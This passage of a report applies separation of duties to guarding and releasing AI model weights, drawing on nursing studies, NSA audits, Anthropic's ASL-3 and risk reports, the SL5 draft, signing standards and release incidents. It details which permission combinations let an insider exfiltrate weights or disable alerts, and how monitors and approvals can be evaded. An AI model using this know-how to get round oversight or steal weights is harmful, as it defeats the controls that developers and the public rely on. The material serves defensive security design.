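Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a simulated emergency with 43 pairs of nurses. A single check caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight 9% of the time, compared with 33% for a double check. A single check caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, compared with 100% for a double check. The second nurse clearly helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. The wrong vial may have been easier to catch because the error is visible on the label, while finding a wrong dose means redoing the calculation.

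Results from ordinary practice are weaker. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 3,296, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the calculated dose, and the other 231 had an incomplete check or none. The researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer errors where the policy required it. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they did so when they had a real doubt.

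*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not establish whether the checks were independent. The review therefore does not settle whether independent checks work, but it gives little support to double checking as it is usually done.

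Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task, probably explains part of this. In a 1979 experiment, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people wearing blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. When people wrongly believed that one other person was shouting with them, they made about 82% as much noise as they did alone. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a colleague will check the dose may take less care, and the colleague may assume that the first nurse got it right. Loafing can't explain everything, though, because even a conscientious second nurse may find it harder to notice a mistake when she has just heard the wrong answer.

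### The NSA after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. That month the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule to stop insiders stealing files. It applied to system administrators, who could otherwise copy files on their own.

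Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general audited some of the reforms. The NSA had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock the server racks inside them and had no guidance on managing the keys. It also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Each additional person with that access is another potential thief and, under a two-person rule, another potential accomplice.

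In a report to Congress covering the six months to March 2018, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms, almost five years after Snowden's leaks. The agency had money, expertise and an unusually strong motive to implement them, so a company should not assume that announcing a two-person rule puts it into effect.

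These audits assessed whether the NSA was following its rule, not whether the rule prevented theft. An unlocked rack lets one person do alone what the policy requires two people to do, but the public findings don't show whether anyone took advantage of that.

### Rare theft and common error

None of this evidence measures how well a second person stops a rare, deliberate theft, and a trial that did would have to be very large. Suppose 1 employee in 10,000 attempts a theft each year, and a two-person rule halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 470,000 employees with the rule and another 470,000 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The lack of a direct demonstration that the rule works is therefore weak evidence against it.

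The hospital studies are the best available evidence on how carefully people check, but they probably overestimate how often a checker would catch a thief. They measure how often nurses catch mistakes such as wrong doses, whereas a thief can deliberately evade the check by waiting for a busy afternoon, picking a careless approver, forging a supporting email, and making the request look like the last hundred honest ones.

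People are also more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. An approver may handle thousands of honest requests and never see a theft. Judging a request is harder than looking for an object, so the percentages may not apply to approvers, but they too are probably more likely to miss a theft when thefts are rare.

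A second person can still deter theft, though not mistakes. A nurse about to misread a label doesn't know it and so can't be deterred, whereas Ivan knows what he plans to do and must decide whether to risk involving Julia. He may give up even if she would have approved the request without reading it, as long as he doesn't know that. A count of rejected requests would not include thefts deterred this way. The deterrent disappears once staff learn that approvals are automatic, and Kerviel, who had worked in the middle office, knew what its checks would miss.

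An organisation can measure how often its approvers carelessly accept bad requests by occasionally sending them a false request that they ought to refuse. If they approve 6 out of 50, the risk of a careless approval is roughly 12% for each such request, and the organisation can test whether a clearer screen or a smaller workload reduces it. These tests don't measure who would agree to collude. To guard against collusion, the organisation has to rely on choosing approvers at random and making it safe to report a colleague who proposes it.

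## Separating duties over the copying and export of model weights

A laboratory's staff may need its model weights every day, but a full copy should leave only when the laboratory decides to send one. Eight duties cover most of the work around the stored files:

- read the weights, by opening the stored files;
- copy them to other storage;
- use the decryption key, which turns the stored files into usable numbers;
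- change who has access;
- open or widen a network path out of the protected environment;
- approve requests for access;
- administer the logs and alerts;
- change the code that runs beside the weights, such as the program that loads them to answer users' questions.

The eight duties form 28 pairs. As with buying and paying, the danger of combining two duties depends on the other controls in place, so the ratings below are illustrations for one invented laboratory. The laboratory encrypts its stored weights. Data can leave the protected environment only through a gateway so slow that the weights would take weeks to pass through, and unusual traffic triggers an alert. Monitoring software cancels any access change that lacks an approved request. The gateway doesn't cover the laboratory's ordinary storage, which holds documents and test results.

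The scale is the one from the buying example, in which a pair is high-risk if honest colleagues would probably not stop the theft.

| | Copy | Use key | Change access | Widen path | Approve requests | Logs and alerts | Change code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Copy | | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
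| Use key | | | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Change access | | | | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Widen path | | | | | Medium | Medium | High |
| Approve requests | | | | | | Medium | Medium |
| Logs and alerts | | | | | | | High |

### The most serious pairs

A thief in this laboratory needs the weights in usable form and a way to get them out without being stopped. Someone who can change the code that runs alongside the weights already has the first, because her code handles them after decryption. Any one of three other duties would give her the second. If she can widen the network path, her code can send everything out before anyone reacts. If she controls the alerts, she can silence the warning and send the weights out slowly over weeks through the existing path. If she can copy files, her code can save the decrypted weights and she can move them to ordinary storage.

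Someone who can both copy the encrypted files and use the key can get the same result without changing the code, by copying the files to ordinary storage and decrypting them there.

The other two high-risk pairs belong to administrators. Someone who can both approve requests and change access can grant any permission in the table to an account she controls. Someone who can both change access and administer the monitoring doesn't need an approved request, because she can switch off the software that checks for one.

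The most awkward pair of duties, reading the weights and using the key, is only medium-risk. Some researchers need both to study a model's internals, and separating them would stop the research. The laboratory therefore has to accept the pair and deny these researchers any way to export the weights. This requires rules about combinations of three duties. Reading the weights, using the key and widening the export path together allow a theft, although no two of them form a high-risk pair. The same is true of reading the weights, using the key and administering the alerts.

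The notation *D* → *q*, for permissions that let their holder obtain another, makes the rules shorter. Two lines record what the code gives away:

{change code} → read

{change code} → use key

Five toxic combinations are then enough:

- copy, use key;
- change access, approve requests;
- change access, administer logs and alerts;
- read, use key, widen path;
- read, use key, administer logs and alerts.

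These cover all six high-risk pairs and both trios. For example, someone who can change code and copy files counts as able to use the key, so she matches the first combination. If the laboratory later finds another way to reach decrypted weights, such as a debugging tool that displays a program's memory, it can add a line for that tool without changing the five combinations.

Two people are enough to keep all five pairs separate. One could read the weights, use the key, change code and change access, while the other copies files, controls the network path, approves requests and manages the logs. Separating every medium-risk pair as well would take at least six people, none of whom would have enough permissions to do the research.

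### Scanning an invented laboratory

Six of the laboratory's employees can perform these duties:

| Person | Job | Duties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karim | Researcher | Read, use key | None |
| Lena | Storage engineer | Copy, use key | Conflict: copy, use key |
| Mei | Platform engineer | Change code, widen path | Conflict: read, use key, widen path |
| Nils | Security analyst | Approve requests, administer logs and alerts | None |
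| Olga | Access administrator | Change access, approve requests | Conflict: change access, approve requests |
| Pavel | Researcher on call | Read, use key, widen path | Conflict: read, use key, widen path |

Checking each of the six people against each of the five rules takes 30 tests and reveals four conflicts. Lena still has the key from a finished project that moved the weights to new storage, so an administrator can remove it. Olga approves requests when a colleague is on holiday, but someone else can do that.

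Mei's case takes more work because she performs both duties. When her program can't reach another system, she opens the connection herself. The laboratory could give control of the network path to a separate team that acts on her requests, though this would sometimes delay her. Pavel has permission to widen the path so that he can rescue a failed training run at night. A scan that tested only the six high-risk pairs would not have flagged him. An on-call network engineer could widen the path instead, which would leave Pavel with the same access as Karim.

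The scan has the blind spots described earlier, such as second accounts. It also leaves out the program that loads the weights, which has its own account. The section on service accounts and AI agents covers such accounts.

### What Anthropic does

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a stronger set of protections against misuse and theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The access expires automatically.

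In this design, a colleague approves the access and one person then acts. How well it protects against a dishonest researcher depends on what she can do before the access expires. Anthropic mainly claims a different benefit, that an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. That claim is easier to accept, because the attacker would still have to get a second person to approve a request. Temporary access also means that fewer accounts can reach the weights at any moment, so the security team has less to monitor.

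The company also limits how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are, a control it described in 2025 as preliminary and more experimental than the rest. The limit works because weights are large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes. The time to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the way out | Time for 2 terabytes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
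| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

At the slower speed, someone who checks outgoing traffic once a day would first see the theft when the thief had about 5% of the file. A detective control, which usually comes too late for a copied file, would then leave time to stop the theft. The limit has to apply to all exits combined, because ten separate exits at 10 megabits per second each would let the whole file out in under two days.

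Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten controls over the weights, several of which correspond to duties in the matrix. Cloud policies limit copying by stopping anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter. The bandwidth controls limit export over the network. A second employee approves access requests, and a central system collects logs and looks for anomalies. For code, Anthropic had already introduced cryptographic signatures and extra reviews of some changes, and had assigned teams to own the critical parts.

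Other controls on the list protect against stolen credentials. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. A thief who copies an employee's login token can't use it from his own computer. These measures do much less to stop an employee using her own login on her approved laptop.

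A list of controls also doesn't show who can change them. An auditor with the matrix would ask whether anyone who can raise the bandwidth limit can also change the code beside the weights, and whether the people who approve requests can edit the record of their approvals. The public documents also don't show how well the controls work. For public safety, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the second-person approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's next Risk Report, describes the same ten controls and adds that the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding weaknesses is sensible, but outsiders then can't tell whether the two-person rule has a known gap.

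The same account describes a failure of a different safeguard that supports keeping logs separate from whatever they record. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from outside workers who rate Claude's answers ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. The traffic included about 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says a later review of retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. If a single setting can turn off both a bandwidth limit and its alert, a person who controls that setting has a toxic combination, even though a scan for such combinations counts only one permission.

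### Insiders outside the scope

ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and some employees. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections.

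Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access, which includes everyone who can ask for the weights through the two-party system. The standard therefore does not cover a researcher with this access who decides to steal the weights, although it does cover an ordinary criminal who takes over her account. In the invented laboratory, at least Karim, Lena, Mei and Pavel would be out of scope, and three of them have conflicts.

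Although Karim is out of scope, he would still need a colleague's approval, and the bandwidth limit would slow him because he can't widen the network path. But Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures are good enough against him. When it launched the protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. Putting those threats second makes some sense, because the main danger Anthropic had in mind was a person or group with basic scientific training using the model to make weapons. Such people are more likely to attack from outside than to have a job with access to the weights.

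But the boundary is hard to apply. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, and recruiting someone with access is an obvious way to spy on a company. Anthropic includes coercing employees among the attacks it considered. If a criminal group threatens Karim until he helps, the group is in scope but Karim is not, so a claim of protection against the group depends on controls that also work against him.

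The exclusion still applied in the February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic explains that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more investment in security than it has made. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states the same limit and says the company believes no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard of defending against both sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

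Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry once AI can do the work of large research teams. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

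Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations unilaterally. Yet in its safety roadmap, it considers it plausible that its systems will reach the stage of automated research, which calls for controls on the CEO, as soon as early 2027. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. It aims to finish a broader programme of security improvements by July 2027, which would be after that stage arrives if the early date proves right.

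### Staff of the companies that host the weights

It is also unclear who counts as an insider when another company hosts the weights. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google develops a competing model. If those companies' machines process the weights, some of their staff can get near systems that ASL-3 is meant to protect.

Security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including suppliers and contractors. On that reading, a data-centre manager at a cloud company could be a sophisticated insider and fall outside the standard. But the list of groups in scope mentions "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, and most readers would put a rival's staff with the spies. On this second reading, the developer has said it is highly protected against people who control the building. The second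 reading seems more natural to me­—

the list would hardly need both entries otherwise—but the policy would be clearer if it placed partners' staff in one group or the other.

How much these people could take depends on the hardware. Cloud companies can build machines so that their staff cannot log in to a customer's work, and a technician with physical access to a rack can't necessarily read its memory. Someone with unlimited time alone with a machine is harder to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

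Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, approval of access and protection against insider threats. The partner's staff would presumably operate many of those controls and keep the entry records, so one company would be responsible for both custody and recording. Evidence that reaches the developer directly would help separate these two duties. For example, a chip can send cryptographic proof of the software it is running before it receives any weights.

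A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk losing its other customers and exposing its managers to criminal charges, so organised theft by the company seems unlikely. Theft by a single dishonest technician seems more likely, and the same separation of duties would help against both.

### The SL5 draft

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what protection against the most capable states might require. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI laboratories, published version 0.1 in March 2026. "SL5" means Security Level 5, a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. This level is meant to protect against attackers who could use the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

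The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue. For dual authorization, NIST lets each organisation choose which acts need two people. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations involving the most capable models or their cryptographic keys. They require at least one of the people authorising an operation on weights to be a custodian vetted at the highest of five levels. They say they rely on two people because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can.

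The rule for physical access is stricter. Only top-level custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. A custodian must stay with everyone else, including staff one level below. Unlike an approval, this keeps a second person involved after the work starts. It also requires enough custodians to cover nights, holidays and every visit by a repair technician.

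Several other requirements separate duties through the design of the system. The machines that handle the weights form an enclave inside a network with no outside connection. Nobody may write code interactively in the enclave, and all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to hold even if other defences fail. Larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media, so an engineer can't raise the limit for convenience. In the invented laboratory, these rules would remove most of the danger Mei and Pavel pose.

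These measures would also be burdensome. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on transfers might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on the physical security to match.

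The draft also warns that current protections on the specialised chips that run AI models can't prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker takes data out by combining operations that are each authorised. An approver who checks each operation separately would see nothing wrong, much as a scan that tests permissions one at a time would miss a toxic combination.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have the chip's built-in software verify the sequence of tasks as well as each task, as a research design called Ascend-CC does. The other is to allow only larger, pre-assembled programs that somebody has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second resembles Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions and has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody certifying the programs correctly.

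### How far the comparison with finance holds

An accounts office can keep the same division of duties for years because few people need to handle the money. Researchers, however, may need the model weights all day. If 200 researchers each request access five times a day, and a careful approval takes two minutes, approvers would have 1,000 requests and about 33 hours of checking every day. They would soon start approving requests without reading them.

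It is better to reduce the number of people who need the weights. Many experiments only need to run the model or measure something inside it through a fixed tool. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to remove standing high-privilege access (Anthropic, 2026). If such tools handled 95% of the work in the example, 50 requests a day would remain, and checking them would take less than two hours.

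A developer that runs a model through a controlled service can also cut off access to it, which it cannot do with a stolen copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Claude models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody reached the weights.

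Reconciliation is harder to apply to model weights, because copying a file doesn't remove the original. A laboratory can partly substitute for it by comparing records of approved requests, uses of the decryption key and the volume of data that left. If the records for one day show 12 approved uses of the key and 13 actual uses, someone has to explain the extra one. As in a stockroom, the person comparing the records should not have access to the weights, and people with that access should not be able to edit the records.

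This comparison works only for what the records cover. A researcher who gets approval for an experiment and then copies the weights during it may leave matching counts. The copying would then show up only in the volume of outgoing data, where it could be hard to spot because a busy service sends out so much legitimate data. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which might help by making it harder to disguise other data as a model's answers.

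The largest difference is that a thief needs to succeed only once. An employee who steals through false invoices usually has to keep doing it. If each of 20 false payments has a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one comes to light is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88%. A single theft of weights with the same 10% chance of discovery succeeds nine times in ten, and discovery helps only if it comes before the copy is complete.

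A laboratory should therefore be much less willing than an accounts office to accept a conflict on the condition that someone reviews the activity later. The matrix, the scan, expiry dates on access and the ban on approving one's own request need little change. But a monthly review that would be adequate for Ana's supplier records is nearly useless for Pavel. If he must keep his access to the weights, the laboratory should remove his control of the network path and keep that path slow enough for somebody else to notice a transfer and stop it.

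## Separating duties over the release of a model

A laboratory can make its weights very hard to steal and still lose control of them by releasing the wrong file, or the right file too early. A bad release is harder to stop than a theft in one respect, because the people requesting it are colleagues doing their jobs, usually with a launch date to meet. How much checking a release needs depends mainly on whether the laboratory could undo it.

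### Three kinds of release

"Release" can mean three acts with very different consequences.

| Release | What leaves the laboratory | Can the laboratory undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the model to users through an app or programming interface | The model's answers | Mostly. It can switch the service off, but cannot take back answers |
| Placing the weights with a hosting partner or outside evaluator | A full copy, under contract | Partly. It can demand deletion, but cannot be sure that no copy remains |
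| Publishing the weights | A copy for anyone who wants one | No, once somebody has downloaded them |

An outside evaluator often doesn't need the weights. If she can test the model through an interface with the usual safeguards switched off, the laboratory can end her access when she finishes. She may need the weights to study the model's internals, but she could do that work on the laboratory's own machines.

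Every approval should specify the kind of release it covers. Otherwise, an executive who agrees that a model is "ready for release", meaning release to paying customers, may unintentionally authorise someone to publish the weights.

### Building, testing, accepting the risk and publishing

Financial firms commonly forbid programmers from putting their own changes into production, the live system that handles real money. A programmer who could deploy her own changes might add a line that sends a few cents of each payment to her account, and no colleague would see the line before it ran.

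For a model, two duties are not enough. A colleague can read a changed line of code and judge what it does, but nobody can read weights that way, so somebody has to test the model. The results rarely settle the matter, so somebody also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That makes four duties and six pairs:

| Duties held together | What one person could do | What one team with one deadline might do |
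| --- | --- | --- |
| Build, test | Train the model on the test questions and report a good score | Test last week's version because the final one is late |
| Build, accept risk | Excuse a weakness she introduced | Leave a known flaw for the next version |
| Build, publish | Send out a file that nobody has tested | Upload a working folder with private files still in it |
| Test, accept risk | Lower the pass mark after seeing the score | Dismiss a failed test as a fluke |
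| Test, publish | Record a pass for a model that failed, and publish it | Start the upload while the last tests are running |
| Accept risk, publish | Release the model before anyone can object | Announce the date, then treat the decision as a formality |

Assigning the duties to four people prevents most of the problems in the middle column but not those in the last one. If all four work for a manager whose bonus depends on launching in June, each has a reason to accept answers that keep the launch on schedule. The tester should therefore report to someone outside the product team, and whoever accepts the risk needs the authority to delay the launch.

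A developer with only three people available could let the person who accepts the risk also publish the model. That person already decides whether to release it, so being able to publish it adds little to their power, provided the publishing software rejects any file without a test record from someone else.

### Reviewing the code

Suppose Quentin builds a release, Rosa tests it, Samir accepts the risk, and Tess publishes it. Quentin starts with code: the training scripts, the settings, and the program that packages the finished files.

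SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, is a set of standards against software tampering. Its *Source* sets out four levels of requirements for source code. At the highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch, the line of code from which an organisation builds its releases. An uploader the organisation trusts counts as one of the two, so her change needs only one other trusted reviewer, while an outsider's change needs two.

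The review must cover the final version of the code, so Quentin cannot get approval and then add a line. Reviewers must see clearly what the code will look like after the change. An approval applies to only one context, such as one branch of one project, and moving the same code elsewhere generally needs another review. If somebody switches off the review requirement, even for an afternoon, any changes made while it is off break the record of continuous control, and the organisation has to start a new one.

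There is one notable exception. An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates other people's components, from two-party review. SLSA allows this only for automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. (The next section takes up automated reviewers.)

Two-party review is much less effective for the weights themselves. The standard requires a readable display of changes only for plain text, and a reviewer who opened two versions of a 2-terabyte file would see columns of numbers. She can check the script that produced the weights, but she needs the build records to check whether that script ran unaltered, and tests to assess what the model learned from it.

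### Tying the test results to the exact file

Rosa's report is useful only if it describes the file that Tess will publish. A matching file name is poor evidence of that, because Quentin could replace the file and keep the name.

A digest, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, is more reliable because changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different digest. Rosa writes the digest into her test record and signs the record with a private key that only she can use. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key made the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.

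One widely used format for such records is in-toto. Under its *Statement layer specification*, software matches a record to a file "purely by digest", whatever the file's name or type. The in-toto format for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning. Samir can therefore see which tests the model failed instead of relying on a summary.

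The laboratory's software should accept only digests from strong algorithms such as SHA-256. A record can list digests from several algorithms, and under the in-toto rules, a file matches if any one of them agrees. The parties decide which algorithms to accept. If the software still accepted MD5, which is old and broken, Quentin could prepare two files with the same MD5 digest and give Rosa the harmless one.

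A model also comes with files for its settings and its tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. A change to either can alter the model's behaviour. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file with its digest and puts one signature over the whole list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) recommends this over separate signatures, which could let the files get out of sync. For a model that users reach through a service, the list should also include the settings of the filters around it, since Rosa's results may depend on them.

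Engineers often convert weights to a less precise number format after testing, to make the model cheaper to run. The converted file has a new digest, so Rosa's record does not cover it. This is inconvenient but correct, because the conversion may have changed how the model behaves. The laboratory can decide in advance which tests Rosa must repeat after a conversion.

### A publishing step that the requester cannot approve

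Tess now asks to publish. If *m* is the set of files and *d(m)* the digest of their list, the publishing software should go ahead only if it holds

build(*d(m)*) signed by *b*, test(*d(m)*) signed by *t*, accept(*d(m)*) signed by *a*

and *b*, *t*, *a* and the publisher *p* are four different people. Samir's statement should also name the kind of release.

Ordinary software tools can enforce part of this. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project can hold a publishing job until a reviewer approves it. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the job's passwords and keys stay locked until then, so Tess cannot use them to publish by hand. The project can also delay the job by up to 30 days, and even one day would give colleagues a chance to object to a release that nobody can undo.

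GitHub's default approval settings are weaker than they look. A project can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one has to approve, so a longer list makes it easier for a requester to find a lenient reviewer. Until October 2023, a listed reviewer could approve a job she had started herself. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced a setting that prevents this, but an administrator has to turn it on. Administrators can also bypass the approval step unless the project disables that power. An auditor should check both settings and then try to get around the approval rule with a test account.

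The npm registry, from which programmers download JavaScript packages, added a similar step in May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue where a new version can wait until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This helps against a thief who has stolen the credentials of an automated build. It helps less against a dishonest maintainer, because the instructions in npm's *Staged publishing* don't require the submitter and approver to be different people. They also let a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one login check, which does little to encourage careful review.

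### Checking what went out

Before the files become public, Rosa should download them from the waiting area, recompute the digests and compare them with the approved list. Working through the list will reveal a missing or altered file but not an extra one, so she also has to check that every file in the waiting area is on the list. After publication she can repeat the comparison from an outside computer, downloading the files as a member of the public would.

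Outsiders cannot download the weights of a model that stays on the laboratory's machines. The program that runs the model can compute the digest of the weights just before loading them and stop if it does not match the expected digest. A hosting partner can do the same with its copy.

### What a signature does not prove

The signatures let Tess's software confirm that Quentin, Rosa and Samir all signed statements about the same files, but not that the statements are true. The Coalition for Secure AI describes each claim as holding "as attested by identity A", and whoever receives the claim still has to decide whether to trust A. If Rosa ran the wrong tests, her signature on the results is still valid. A signature also doesn't guarantee that a model is fair or performs well, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

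Someone inside the laboratory could also tamper with the weights between the end of training and the first signature, and every later check would then accept the altered file. The coalition therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and considers a further signed statement at publication useful.

Three signatures prove little if one person can use all three keys. Permission to sign as a builder and permission to sign as a tester form a toxic combination, which the laboratory should add to its rule set.

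### Three releases that went wrong

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team based in China published a language model called WizardLM-2, including its weights, and withdrew it within hours. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had downloaded the model before the withdrawal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, and copies spread.

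In a news report quoted by Slashdot, an employee said that Microsoft policy already required a second party, the company's Deployment Safety Board, to approve any model before publication. Evidently the team could still upload one without that approval. Requiring another signature would not have prevented the release, but locking the publishing account until the board approved probably would have.

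In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and in early March somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Having a second person review each application would probably not have prevented this, since a recipient who later leaks a model can look like any other researcher. The number of recipients matters more. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred.

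The third case involved source code instead of weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that pointed to an archive of the tool's source code on the company's cloud storage. The archive held about 500,000 lines, and copies were on GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

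A second approver might not have caught this from a list of code changes, which could have looked normal. She would have had a better chance if she had compared the list of files in the finished package with the list for the previous version, though she might still have missed one odd entry among many. A program that rejects unexpected files is more dependable. A signature would not have helped if Anthropic had signed the package with the file in it. The archive was also reachable from outside, and blocking outside access to it would have kept the source code private despite the packaging mistake.

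Days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. When a storage setting makes files public, nobody asks for approval, so an approver has no chance to refuse. Keeping storage private by default protects against this better than an approval requirement does.

### Who signs off in the laboratories

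Company policies mostly deal with who accepts the risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before its 2026 revisions, gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Microsoft says that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had procedures dating from 2021 and reviewed models including GPT-4.

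An advisory group is not a second approver if leaders can overrule it. Naming two people for a decision comes closer to a two-person rule, but an auditor would still need to know what happens when they disagree and whether the publishing system checks for both approvals.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

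The Code's security provisions cover models that pose "systemic risk". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a requirement for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The measures include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats, according to a summary by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. The law firm BCLP says a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. The developer should also clearly allocate responsibility for overseeing the risks, at senior level where appropriate. A company could do that by making one executive responsible, so this is not in itself a two-person rule.

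California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must also describe how the developer reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The section doesn't specify who must approve deployment, and it doesn't require a second approver.

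New York's version has almost the same list of framework requirements, also with no two-person rule. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" these matters, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

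However, a developer can create a binding rule for itself, because both laws require it to comply with the framework it publishes. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a laboratory's framework requires two people to approve every publication of weights, letting Tess publish alone could break the law. Lawyers may therefore be reluctant to include such a promise. Both laws allow the developer to redact the published framework to protect cybersecurity, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

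New York's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating it. A developer that sends weights to an outside evaluator therefore doesn't have to publish the report that must accompany a deployment, although sending weights may be much harder to undo than opening a chat service. The developer must still describe how it protects unreleased weights.

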